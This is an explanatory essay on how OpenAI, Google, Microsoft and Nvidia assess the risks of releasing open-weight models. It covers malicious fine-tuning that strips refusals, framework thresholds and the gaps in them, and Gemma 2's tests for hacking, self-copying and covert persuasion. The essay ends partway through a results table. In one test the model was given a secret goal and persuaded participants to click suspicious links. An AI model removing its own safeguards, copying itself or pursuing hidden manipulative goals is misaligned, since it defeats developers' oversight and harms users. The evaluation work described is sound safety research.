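# How developers of closed AI models assess the models they release openly

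## What a safety framework has to decide when weights are released

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model does with an input. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or it can publish the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are, because most developers don't release the training data and code.

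Several large AI companies keep their strongest model closed, offering it only through their own products and interfaces, and publish the weights of smaller models. These companies have also written safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Such frameworks suit models that stay on the company's own servers fairly well, but they suit published weights much less well because the company can never take them back.

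### The developers

OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models, Google the Gemma family and Microsoft the Phi family. xAI and Meta have released weights too.

Nvidia only partly fits the pattern, because its main language models, the Nemotron family, are open and do not trail a stronger closed Nvidia model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists Nvidia and Meta among the companies that favour open weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those that favour closed frontier models. The division is less clear in practice, since Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

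Anthropic did not sign, and it has no open release to examine. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic's Claude models are closed. In a hostile column from July 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) wrote that the company "has so far refused to release any open weight models". Masnick made the remark in passing and could have overlooked a small research model, but would hardly have overlooked a Claude model with published weights.

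### Serving a model and publishing it

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) lists several protections that OpenAI used when it began rolling out GPT-5.6 in June 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse prohibited requests about hacking and biology. It also screened answers as the model produced them, could pause a risky request for a more capable model to review, and looked for patterns of misuse across accounts. Only the refusals are in the weights, so someone who downloaded the model would get none of the other protections, which run on OpenAI's side.

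A company that serves a model can also choose its customers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted users, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company can also ban customers. Anthropic banned accounts after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News notes that the closed system helped make the discovery possible. Finally, the company can fix the model for all users at once or shut it down.

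A developer loses these options once it publishes the weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it and share it.

The released weights retain the model's trained refusals, but fine-tuning can easily remove them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, typically on a much smaller set of examples. It is one of the main attractions of open weights because it lets users adapt a model to legal drafting, for example, or to a language that its developer neglected. But fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests teaches the model to stop refusing. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars of computing, one of several such results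 that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the attacker doesn't need to write the examples, because the safety-trained model will produce them if prompted suitably. They add that a single skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for people with no skill to download.

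Users of closed models also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals, and researchers have removed protections from these models through fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

A smaller model is usually less capable, which is much of the reason companies feel able to give it away, but it is also easier to run and retrain. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) (a model card describes a model's training, tests and limits), the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. For the very largest open models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because few others can afford the hardware. Hardware costs are less of a barrier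 to misuse when the model is smaller.

### From test to threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical safety framework. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, High capability, when it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

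The procedure then runs in order. Before deployment, staff run automated tests for which they have fixed indicative scores in advance. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has stayed below it, or needs deeper study. The scores inform that decision without settling it. If the model has reached High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it has not, the group can recommend no further action. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.)

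The framework describes three ways in which safeguards could stop a malicious user. The model might refuse robustly enough that nobody can persuade it to comply, monitoring might catch the user before the harm grows too large, or the developer might give access only to people it has reason to trust. When the weights are released, the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies because it cannot see them running, and it cannot limit access to trusted people because everyone has access. Refusal still works on a downloaded copy, but only until somebody removes it by fine-tuning.

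Filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a more lasting protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Tse and colleagues also rate it highly, but warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool.

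If a served model crosses a threshold, the developer can compensate with safeguards. That option is mostly unavailable for an open release, so the decision to release depends almost entirely on the claim that the model is below the threshold. The developer's evidence for that claim therefore matters a good deal.

### Three questions about an open release

1. Is the model below the threshold as shipped?
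2. Is it still below the threshold after hostile modification?
3. Does it add much to what existing open models already allow?

To assess a model as shipped, a developer tests it with its safety training intact. This is the least informative test for an open release, because a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer.

To assess the risk of hostile modification, the developer has to modify its own model as an attacker would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, named this method malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then measures how capable it has become. Part of this work is anti-refusal training, which makes the model comply with requests it had learned to refuse, and the rest improves its skill in the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus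 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this kind of worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before release. Such testing is not yet routine engineering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved technical problems and find little research on safety tools made for open weights.

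The last question concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The other two concern absolute risk, the risk that the model poses regardless of what else is available. A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. OpenAI asked all three questions about gpt-oss in August 2025.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer measures dangerous biological skill on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets its threshold at 50. Its new model scores 30 as shipped and 45 after malicious fine-tuning. The best existing open model scores 43. These numbers are invented, and real assessments use several tests and a good deal of judgement instead of a single score.

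| Question | Fine-tuned score of 45 | Fine-tuned score of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold as shipped? | Yes, by 20 points | Yes, by 20 points |
| Still below after hostile modification? | Yes, by 5 points | No, 2 points above |
| How much does it add to existing open models? | 2 points | 9 points |

With a fine-tuned score of 45, the model passes by five points. A margin of twenty points looks comfortable, but five does not, because the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to draw out the most the model can do. A better-equipped attacker might reach 52, which is above the threshold. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds for open weights may need to be lower than those for served models. If this developer had used a threshold of 40 for its open releases, the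 model would have failed with the same score.

If the fine-tuned score is instead 52, the result for the model as shipped is the same, so a developer who tested only that version would release it without concern. A developer who had also fine-tuned the model would know that anyone with the same skill can take it over the threshold, and that no monitoring or access control can compensate. Under the framework's ordinary logic, that developer should not release the weights.

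Marginal risk can also favor release. If the best existing open model scored 53, the new model would still be above the threshold, but an attacker would gain little from it because a better model could already be downloaded. Some people would release it for that reason. But if the best open model starts at 43 and each of four successive releases adds two points, the fourth scores 51, even though each increase looks negligible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

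The comparison also has to treat both models the same way. If the 43 is for a rival model as its developer released it, an attacker could fine-tune that model too, perhaps raising it to 48, and the new model at 45 would then add nothing. Comparing a fine-tuned model with unmodified rivals therefore tends to exaggerate what the release adds, though this errs on the side of caution.

### Found below and presumed below

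The developer in the example tested its model and found it to be below the threshold. A developer can also skip the tests and presume that a model is below the threshold because it is small, less capable than the developer's flagship, or derived from a model that has already passed.

OpenAI's framework applies only to deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils (trains to imitate a stronger model), fine-tunes or compresses from one that stayed below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think that capability has jumped. Publishing weights is one of the changes that can bring an existing model back into scope.

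There is a decent case for presuming that very weak models are low-risk. Testing takes money and expert time, and a model that struggles with basic tasks does not need a biosecurity study. Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post for the company that the risk of open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", but in the same passage he welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter, saying that developers should not release open weights without evaluating the risks and that the evaluation should account for fine-tuning.

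A presumption's reliability depends on what it is based on, and model size is a rough guide. In OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss's general ability, the smaller model scored 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions without tools, compared with 80.1 for the larger model. But it scored slightly higher on a 2025 mathematics competition with tools, 98.7 per cent to 97.9. Knowledge seems to shrink with size more reliably than reasoning does, so the presumption is probably safer when the danger comes from knowing obscure facts.

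Trailing the flagship was enough to show that an open model was below the threshold only while flagships were below it themselves, so the argument gets weaker as flagships improve. On the invented scale, where the threshold is 50, any model that trails a flagship scoring 48 on the same test is also below the threshold. But if the flagship scores 80, a model can trail it by 20 points and still be well over the threshold.

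The most common mixture of measurement and assumption is easy to miss. If a developer tests a model only as shipped and it scores 30 against a threshold of 50, the developer has shown that the shipped model is below the threshold. It has also assumed, perhaps without writing it down, that no attacker can add 20 points. Even the gpt-oss assessment contains an assumption of this kind. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker would in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, the two areas where it saw a plausible chance of reaching High capability. For AI self-improvement, it tested only the shipped model and did not measure the effect of hostile training.

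## 2023 to 2026: what the frameworks say about open weights

Whether an open release gets a serious safety test depends first on whether the developer's framework covers it. OpenAI's framework covers any release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level. Microsoft and Nvidia start by comparing a model with the most advanced existing ones, and this step can exclude a small open model before anyone has measured how dangerous it is.

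### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This beta version graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk. OpenAI dropped the two lower grades in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, because they had played no part in its work under the framework. It also stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

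Version 2 has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. Critical, the higher one, is for models that create a route to severe harm with no real precedent, such as helping an expert develop a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

OpenAI defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021. Nearly all the capable open models came later, so the comparison excludes them, and the threshold stays the same no matter how many of them are already available to download.

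Besides the rule that publishing weights can bring a model back into scope, one passage, on elicitation, bears directly on open releases. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so testers should use the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that hardly ever refuses. They should also allow for the access outsiders will have, and OpenAI's example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

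This is only an example in brackets. OpenAI doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to do, on what data or with what budget, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a weak attempt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, notes more generally that the document omits details of the capability tests. Still, the example links publication to fine-tuning, which neither Microsoft nor Nvidia does.

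Under OpenAI's scope rule, a model that trails every rival is still covered if it has a plausible chance of reaching High. Someone has to judge that chance before testing begins, and the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. The exemption for distilled models should become less useful over time, because it does not cover a small model that OpenAI trains to imitate a flagship above High.

The framework also requires security controls for any model at High. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that in the beta, such security was meant to stop the model from leaking out of the company. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose. For AI self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard that version 2 lists at High, and even there it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish a High model and comply.

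If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements while leaving its thresholds unchanged. It must rigorously confirm the facts, find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI would struggle to show that it met the last condition if both models had open weights, because anyone could download them and strip out their refusals.

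The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact them. It does not define "major deployment", so the promise may not cover a small open model.

OpenAI has since published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. The April 2025 version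 of the Preparedness Framework applied to gpt-oss.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, lists four versions of its framework on its page *Frontier safety*: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). All four are built around Critical Capability Levels. Google defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

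That definition suits open weights well because it is based on how dangerous a model would be with no protection, and an attacker can put a downloaded model in roughly that condition.

The framework's scope is less suitable for open models. Google DeepMind presents the framework as a set of protocols for its most advanced models. Gemma is less capable than the closed Gemini models, so it is not an obvious candidate for a full assessment, although the definition of the levels does not exclude small models. Google could reasonably presume that Gemma is below any level that Gemini has not reached, but it could not presume the same about a level that Gemini has reached.

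Google DeepMind has expanded the list of dangers its Frontier Safety Framework tracks. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and required evaluations of how close a model was to a critical level, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

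Version 3.0 also changed how Google reaches a decision. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would build on its early-warning tests with a wider assessment, ending in an explicit judgement about whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside the Critical Capability Levels.

The newest version is the first with a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, welcomes the additional capability levels and a stricter security standard but finds the governance section thin. Its main complaint is that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. This is a bigger problem for an open release, because an outside critic who spots a mistake after publication can't get the model withdrawn.

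### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) assesses models in two stages. Staff first run benchmarks of general ability, covering reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, staff assess it more deeply for three dangerous abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; helping with cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research.

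The deeper assessment rates each ability low, medium, high or critical. If a model is rated low or medium, Microsoft may deploy it under its normal rules. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards that lower the rating. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough. A model rates high on weapons if, for instance, it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education make and deliver a known weapon.

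This second stage would be a decent test of an open model. Microsoft tells its testers to draw out the model's full capabilities and to extrapolate to the resources that likely attackers would have. It lists fine-tuning on the dangerous skill as one way to draw out capabilities but doesn't require any particular technique. The decision to publish weights also does not trigger the assessment.

When assessors using Microsoft's framework judge how much help a model gives, they consider what it adds to the tools already available, including current open-weight models. This makes marginal risk part of the rating, whereas OpenAI measures its biological threshold against a fixed 2021 baseline. Under Microsoft's approach, each capable open release can make the next one look less helpful to an attacker.

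Microsoft's safeguards are also poorly suited to open weights. The examples it gives include refusals, monitoring for abuse and early access for trusted users. After adding safeguards, staff rate the model again, and the new rating must be medium or lower. A model could receive that rating because of refusals that a user removes on the day of release, and Microsoft has no separate rule for this case.

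Microsoft's executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The company says it will publish the model's capabilities, limitations and risk rating, along with the relevant evaluations, but will withhold information that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks, though Microsoft was still working out how to rate them. More importantly, it changes which models undergo the first-stage benchmarks. Originally, Microsoft ran them on models that it expected to have frontier capabilities and on any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. It now runs them on models that fall under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the governor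 signed in September 2025 (Jones Day, *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis describes the Californian law as aimed at developers using an extraordinarily high amount of computing power.

Microsoft also covers models that it fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing that went into the base model. After a model's first deeper assessment, Microsoft will repeat the assessment if the model's risk profile changes, for example because users gain the ability to fine-tune it. This comes close to a rule for open weights, but it applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment.

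### A Phi-sized model under Microsoft's rules

Take a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is about the size of a larger Phi model. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for every token, so pre-training takes roughly

6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

Under the 2025 version, the model goes through these steps:

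1. Microsoft compares the computing with its limit of 10^26 operations. The model used less than one per cent of that.
2. Microsoft asks whether the team is aiming for frontier capabilities or might have reached them. A footnote defines these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The team wanted a small, efficient model, so the answer is no.
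3. The model therefore skips the first-stage benchmarks, and with them the deeper assessment.
4. It goes through Microsoft's general AI governance programme, which covers all of the company's models, and can be published if it passes.

Suppose staff run the benchmarks anyway, and the model scores 75 in mathematics when the best existing model scores 80. It still doesn't qualify for the deeper assessment because it hasn't gone beyond the frontier. Nobody has fine-tuned it on weapons or hacking, and the framework hasn't required anyone to ask how much it would help an attacker.

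The 2026 version gives the same result for different reasons. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's limit is 10^26. Our model used about a twelfth of the lower figure. If Microsoft later turned it into a reasoning model, the new fine-tuning rule would apply only if that extra training took more than 2.8 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to training the same model on another 3.3 trillion tokens. An attacker could remove the model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute.

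The 2026 text is also unclear about larger models. Microsoft still sends a model to the deeper assessment if it demonstrates frontier capabilities, but has deleted the footnote that defined those capabilities. Staff may still apply the old definition, or they may now use a looser one that would cover more models.

### Nvidia's risk assessment

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out Nvidia's rules, which apply from August 2025. There was probably an earlier edition, because *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, links to a document at the same web address.

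Nvidia defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. This definition is narrow, because a model that equalled the best would not qualify, and one that did qualify would stop qualifying once a better model appeared. Nvidia stated that it was not developing any frontier models.

By March 2026, Nvidia was describing its plans differently. It announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would work with it on open, "frontier-level" models (Nvidia, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the earlier statement, because a model can be at the frontier without exceeding it, but it shows how little the formal definition covers.

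Nvidia rates every model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it acts, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's preliminary risk score. Simkin and colleagues consider these factors a better guide to risk than computing power, though they acknowledge that the simplified method has reliability problems.

The score determines how much scrutiny follows. At a score of 1 or 2, the engineers document their evaluation results. At 3, they also document the safeguards and review them periodically. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. A score of 5 requires the same assessment with approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

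### A Nemotron-sized model under Nvidia's rules

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released on 11 August 2026, is a language model with 30 billion parameters. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) describes the Nemotron family as open models for building specialised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The risk document does not score any Nemotron model, so the scores below come from two ways of applying its published criteria to a model of this kind.

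| Criterion | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | No particular industry: 1 | No particular industry: 1 |
| Capabilities | Text generation: 2 | Wide variety of undefined capabilities: 5 |
| Autonomy | Answers requests: 1 | Non-deterministic agent: 3 |
| Overall score | 2 | 5 |

On the narrow reading, the engineers record their test results and Nvidia publishes the weights, while the broad reading requires a detailed assessment of the same model and the consent of an independent committee. The model would score a 4 if it fell into the middle category, which covers a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities.

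The broad reading seems more natural for a general-purpose language model, because users constantly find uses for it that its developer never listed. But Simkin and colleagues treat a score of 5 as the category for frontier models, and Nvidia says it doesn't build any. An Nvidia employee who started from that statement could in good faith arrive at a lower score.

Nvidia lets teams lower a model's risk score by restricting the model to uses they have tested. But they must enforce the restriction technically, which they can't do when other people run the model on their own computers.

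A detailed assessment would not necessarily examine hostile fine-tuning. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for very low probability to 4 for high. The other four values run from 0.5 to 2 and are higher for a hazard that is lasting, sudden, hidden or random. The formula does not include the number of people harmed, so an event of very low probability gets at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, whether it would kill ten people or a million. Nvidia's worked example, about disinformation, starts at 49, a score that no combination of the published values can produce.

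The example's score falls from 49 to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. Someone running a downloaded copy can omit the prompt filter and the rate limit. They can also omit the watermark if separate software adds it during generation. Nvidia acknowledges that there are fewer opportunities to reduce risk when people can download a model, but sets no stricter threshold for those models.

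Nvidia lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as hazards of frontier models. It proposes testing for them with public benchmarks, attacks by human testers and its own vulnerability scanner, Garak, but sets no capability threshold for any of them. It also plans to restrict the fine-tuning of frontier models in its own customisation software. This shows that Nvidia had considered hostile retraining, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model with other software.

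The results go into the model card. Nvidia has no rule for lowering its requirements because of a rival's release, but its definition of a frontier model has some of the same effect, because the standard for counting as frontier rises when a rival publishes a better model.

### Should testing follow the frontier?

Developers have to choose which models to assess fully, and they have good reasons to concentrate on the strongest. Weak models seldom justify the cost of a full assessment, and Microsoft points out that it develops many models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, discusses how to identify the training runs that warrant more extensive evaluation.

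A comparison with the frontier also stays current as models improve, while a fixed limit on computing power becomes outdated. Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that computing power correlates imperfectly with performance, and it planned to revisit its figure as training became more efficient.

The best argument for these triggers is that leaving weaker models unassessed used to carry little risk. That was still true when Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

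But OpenAI added in the same document that it was close to developing more dangerous systems. In August 2026 it disclosed that its unreleased Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. A small model can be much less capable than Astra and still exceed the High threshold.

Microsoft's 2025 definition makes this worse because it refers to the frontier as a whole. If a competitor releases a better closed model, a Microsoft model needs a higher score to qualify for a deeper assessment, even though the Microsoft model is as dangerous as before. General benchmarks can also miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one subject, such as biology, because its training data contained a lot of material on that subject.

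The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that can affect when developers need to assess a model. Published weights can't be recalled, so a company that tests a small model only after releasing its weights can't do much with the result.

The current rules set a minimum. Microsoft reviews all its models under its general programme, Nvidia can choose the stricter score, and either company can run extra tests. But outsiders have little basis for predicting what the companies will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, criticises vague commitments that make company decisions difficult to predict. It estimates that a developer adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the current median.

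Sorting models by their distance from the frontier still seems defensible for those that stay on a company's servers, but it looks much harder to defend for open weights now that flagships may have passed the thresholds. Developers could improve on it with fairly little effort by giving every open release a short test of dangerous skills, with refusals removed, and fully assessing any model that scores anywhere near a threshold. Both companies already have part of this. Nvidia's document names WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and Microsoft intends to move its first-stage screening towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as the methods mature.

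The table compares the latest versions described above.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Models in scope | Any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Google's most advanced models | Models under frontier AI laws, and heavily fine-tuned ones | All models receive a preliminary score |
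| Route to a fuller assessment | Safety Advisory Group requests it after automated tests | Evaluations of closeness to critical levels, then a wider risk assessment | Frontier capabilities on general benchmarks | Score of 4 or 5 |
| Main dangers tracked | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Biosecurity, cyber, AI research and misalignment, manipulation | Weapons, cyber, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, discrimination |
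| Levels | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Low, medium, high, critical | Model score of 1 to 5; hazard score of 1 to 64 |
| Treatment of open weights and rival models | Fine-tune if releasing weights; a rival's release may lower safeguards, on conditions | Critical levels describe the danger without mitigations | Fine-tuning is one testing option; existing open models form part of the baseline | Concedes that downloads allow fewer safeguards; no fine-tuning test required |
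| Decision and publication | Leadership decides; results and reasoning published for major deployments | Mostly internal judgement | Executive officers decide; evaluations and risk rating published | Approval depends on the score; results go in the model card |

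## 2024 to spring 2025: Gemma, Phi and Nemotron before gpt-oss

Developers mostly test the safety of a language model in two ways. Refusal tests measure how often the model complies with harmful requests. Capability tests measure how well it performs a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated server. Capability tests matter more for open-weight models, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

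Google and Microsoft published several generations of open models before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Most of the safety results they reported come from refusal tests or benchmarks of toxicity and bias, with Google's Gemma 2 the main exception.

### Gemma 1: toxicity, bias and a frank admission

Google released the first Gemma models in early 2024, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. It published each size as a pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to hold a conversation, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Someone who wanted a Gemma without refusals could download the pre-trained version, though they would have to train it to follow instructions themselves.

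*Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) reported scores on public benchmarks of toxicity, social bias and truthfulness. People also compared Gemma's answers with those of Mistral 7B, a rival open model, on about 400 prompts testing basic safety. An updated 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 63.5 per cent of these comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Google's staff also did some red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). None of the published results shows how much Gemma could help somebody make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

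Google's terms of use prohibited harmful uses, but Mesnard and colleagues admitted in the paper that they could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes. They added that the release was irreversible and that there was no established way to evaluate open models. They wrote that Google might try longer testing or staggered releases as capabilities advanced.

Google concluded that Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on overall AI risk because people could already use larger systems. This argument about marginal risk was probably right for these models. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma would have been little help to someone trying to cause harm. It solved about a third of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and a quarter of those in MATH, a set of competition problems.

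### Gemma 2: hacking, self-copying and persuasion

Google tested the next generation, Gemma 2, much more thoroughly. The models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports how the largest did on dangerous-capability tests that Google DeepMind had also used on its closed Gemini models.

Google tested Gemma 2's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and find a secret piece of text. Gemma 2 solved 34 of the 76 challenges in InterCode-CTF, the easiest set. It solved one of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 based on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. Google left out any InterCode challenge that needed internet access, so these scores aren't comparable with other developers' results.

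A separate group of multiple-choice questions tested whether the model could spot security flaws in code. Gemma 2 did little better than chance on most of these tests, but it scored 72 per cent on SecretPatch, where Gemini 1.0 Ultra had scored 74.

The self-proliferation tests measured whether a model could copy itself to other machines and obtain the computing power to keep running. There were ten challenges, such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 completed none of them, not even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet, but it reached 22 of the 45 intermediate milestones. Google also estimated how much information a human expert would have to supply to get the model through every task, with a lower number meaning a more capable model. The estimate was 12,462 bits for Gemma 2, 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

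The persuasion tests used paid volunteers recruited online:

- **Building rapport.** Participants role-played catching up with an old friend. Afterwards 80 per cent said they had felt a personal connection with the model, and 75 per cent wanted to speak to it again.
- **Hidden agenda.** Participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn, but Google had given the model a secret goal. It persuaded 34 per cent to click a suspicious link, 9 per cent to look up a researcher's email address and 11 per cent to run obscure code in their browser.
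- **Money.** The model tried to talk participants into giving part of a £20 bonus to charity. They gave no more than people who had not talked to a chatbot at all, within the margin of error.
- **False beliefs.** The model argued for the right or wrong answer to a simple factual question. It moved people towards right answers about as well as a human did. When it argued for wrong answers it had no measurable effect, whereas human persuaders shifted beliefs by 23 per cent on average.

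The table sets some of these results beside those of two closed Gemini models.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack The Box challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, complete challenges | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
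| Self-proliferation, milestones | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
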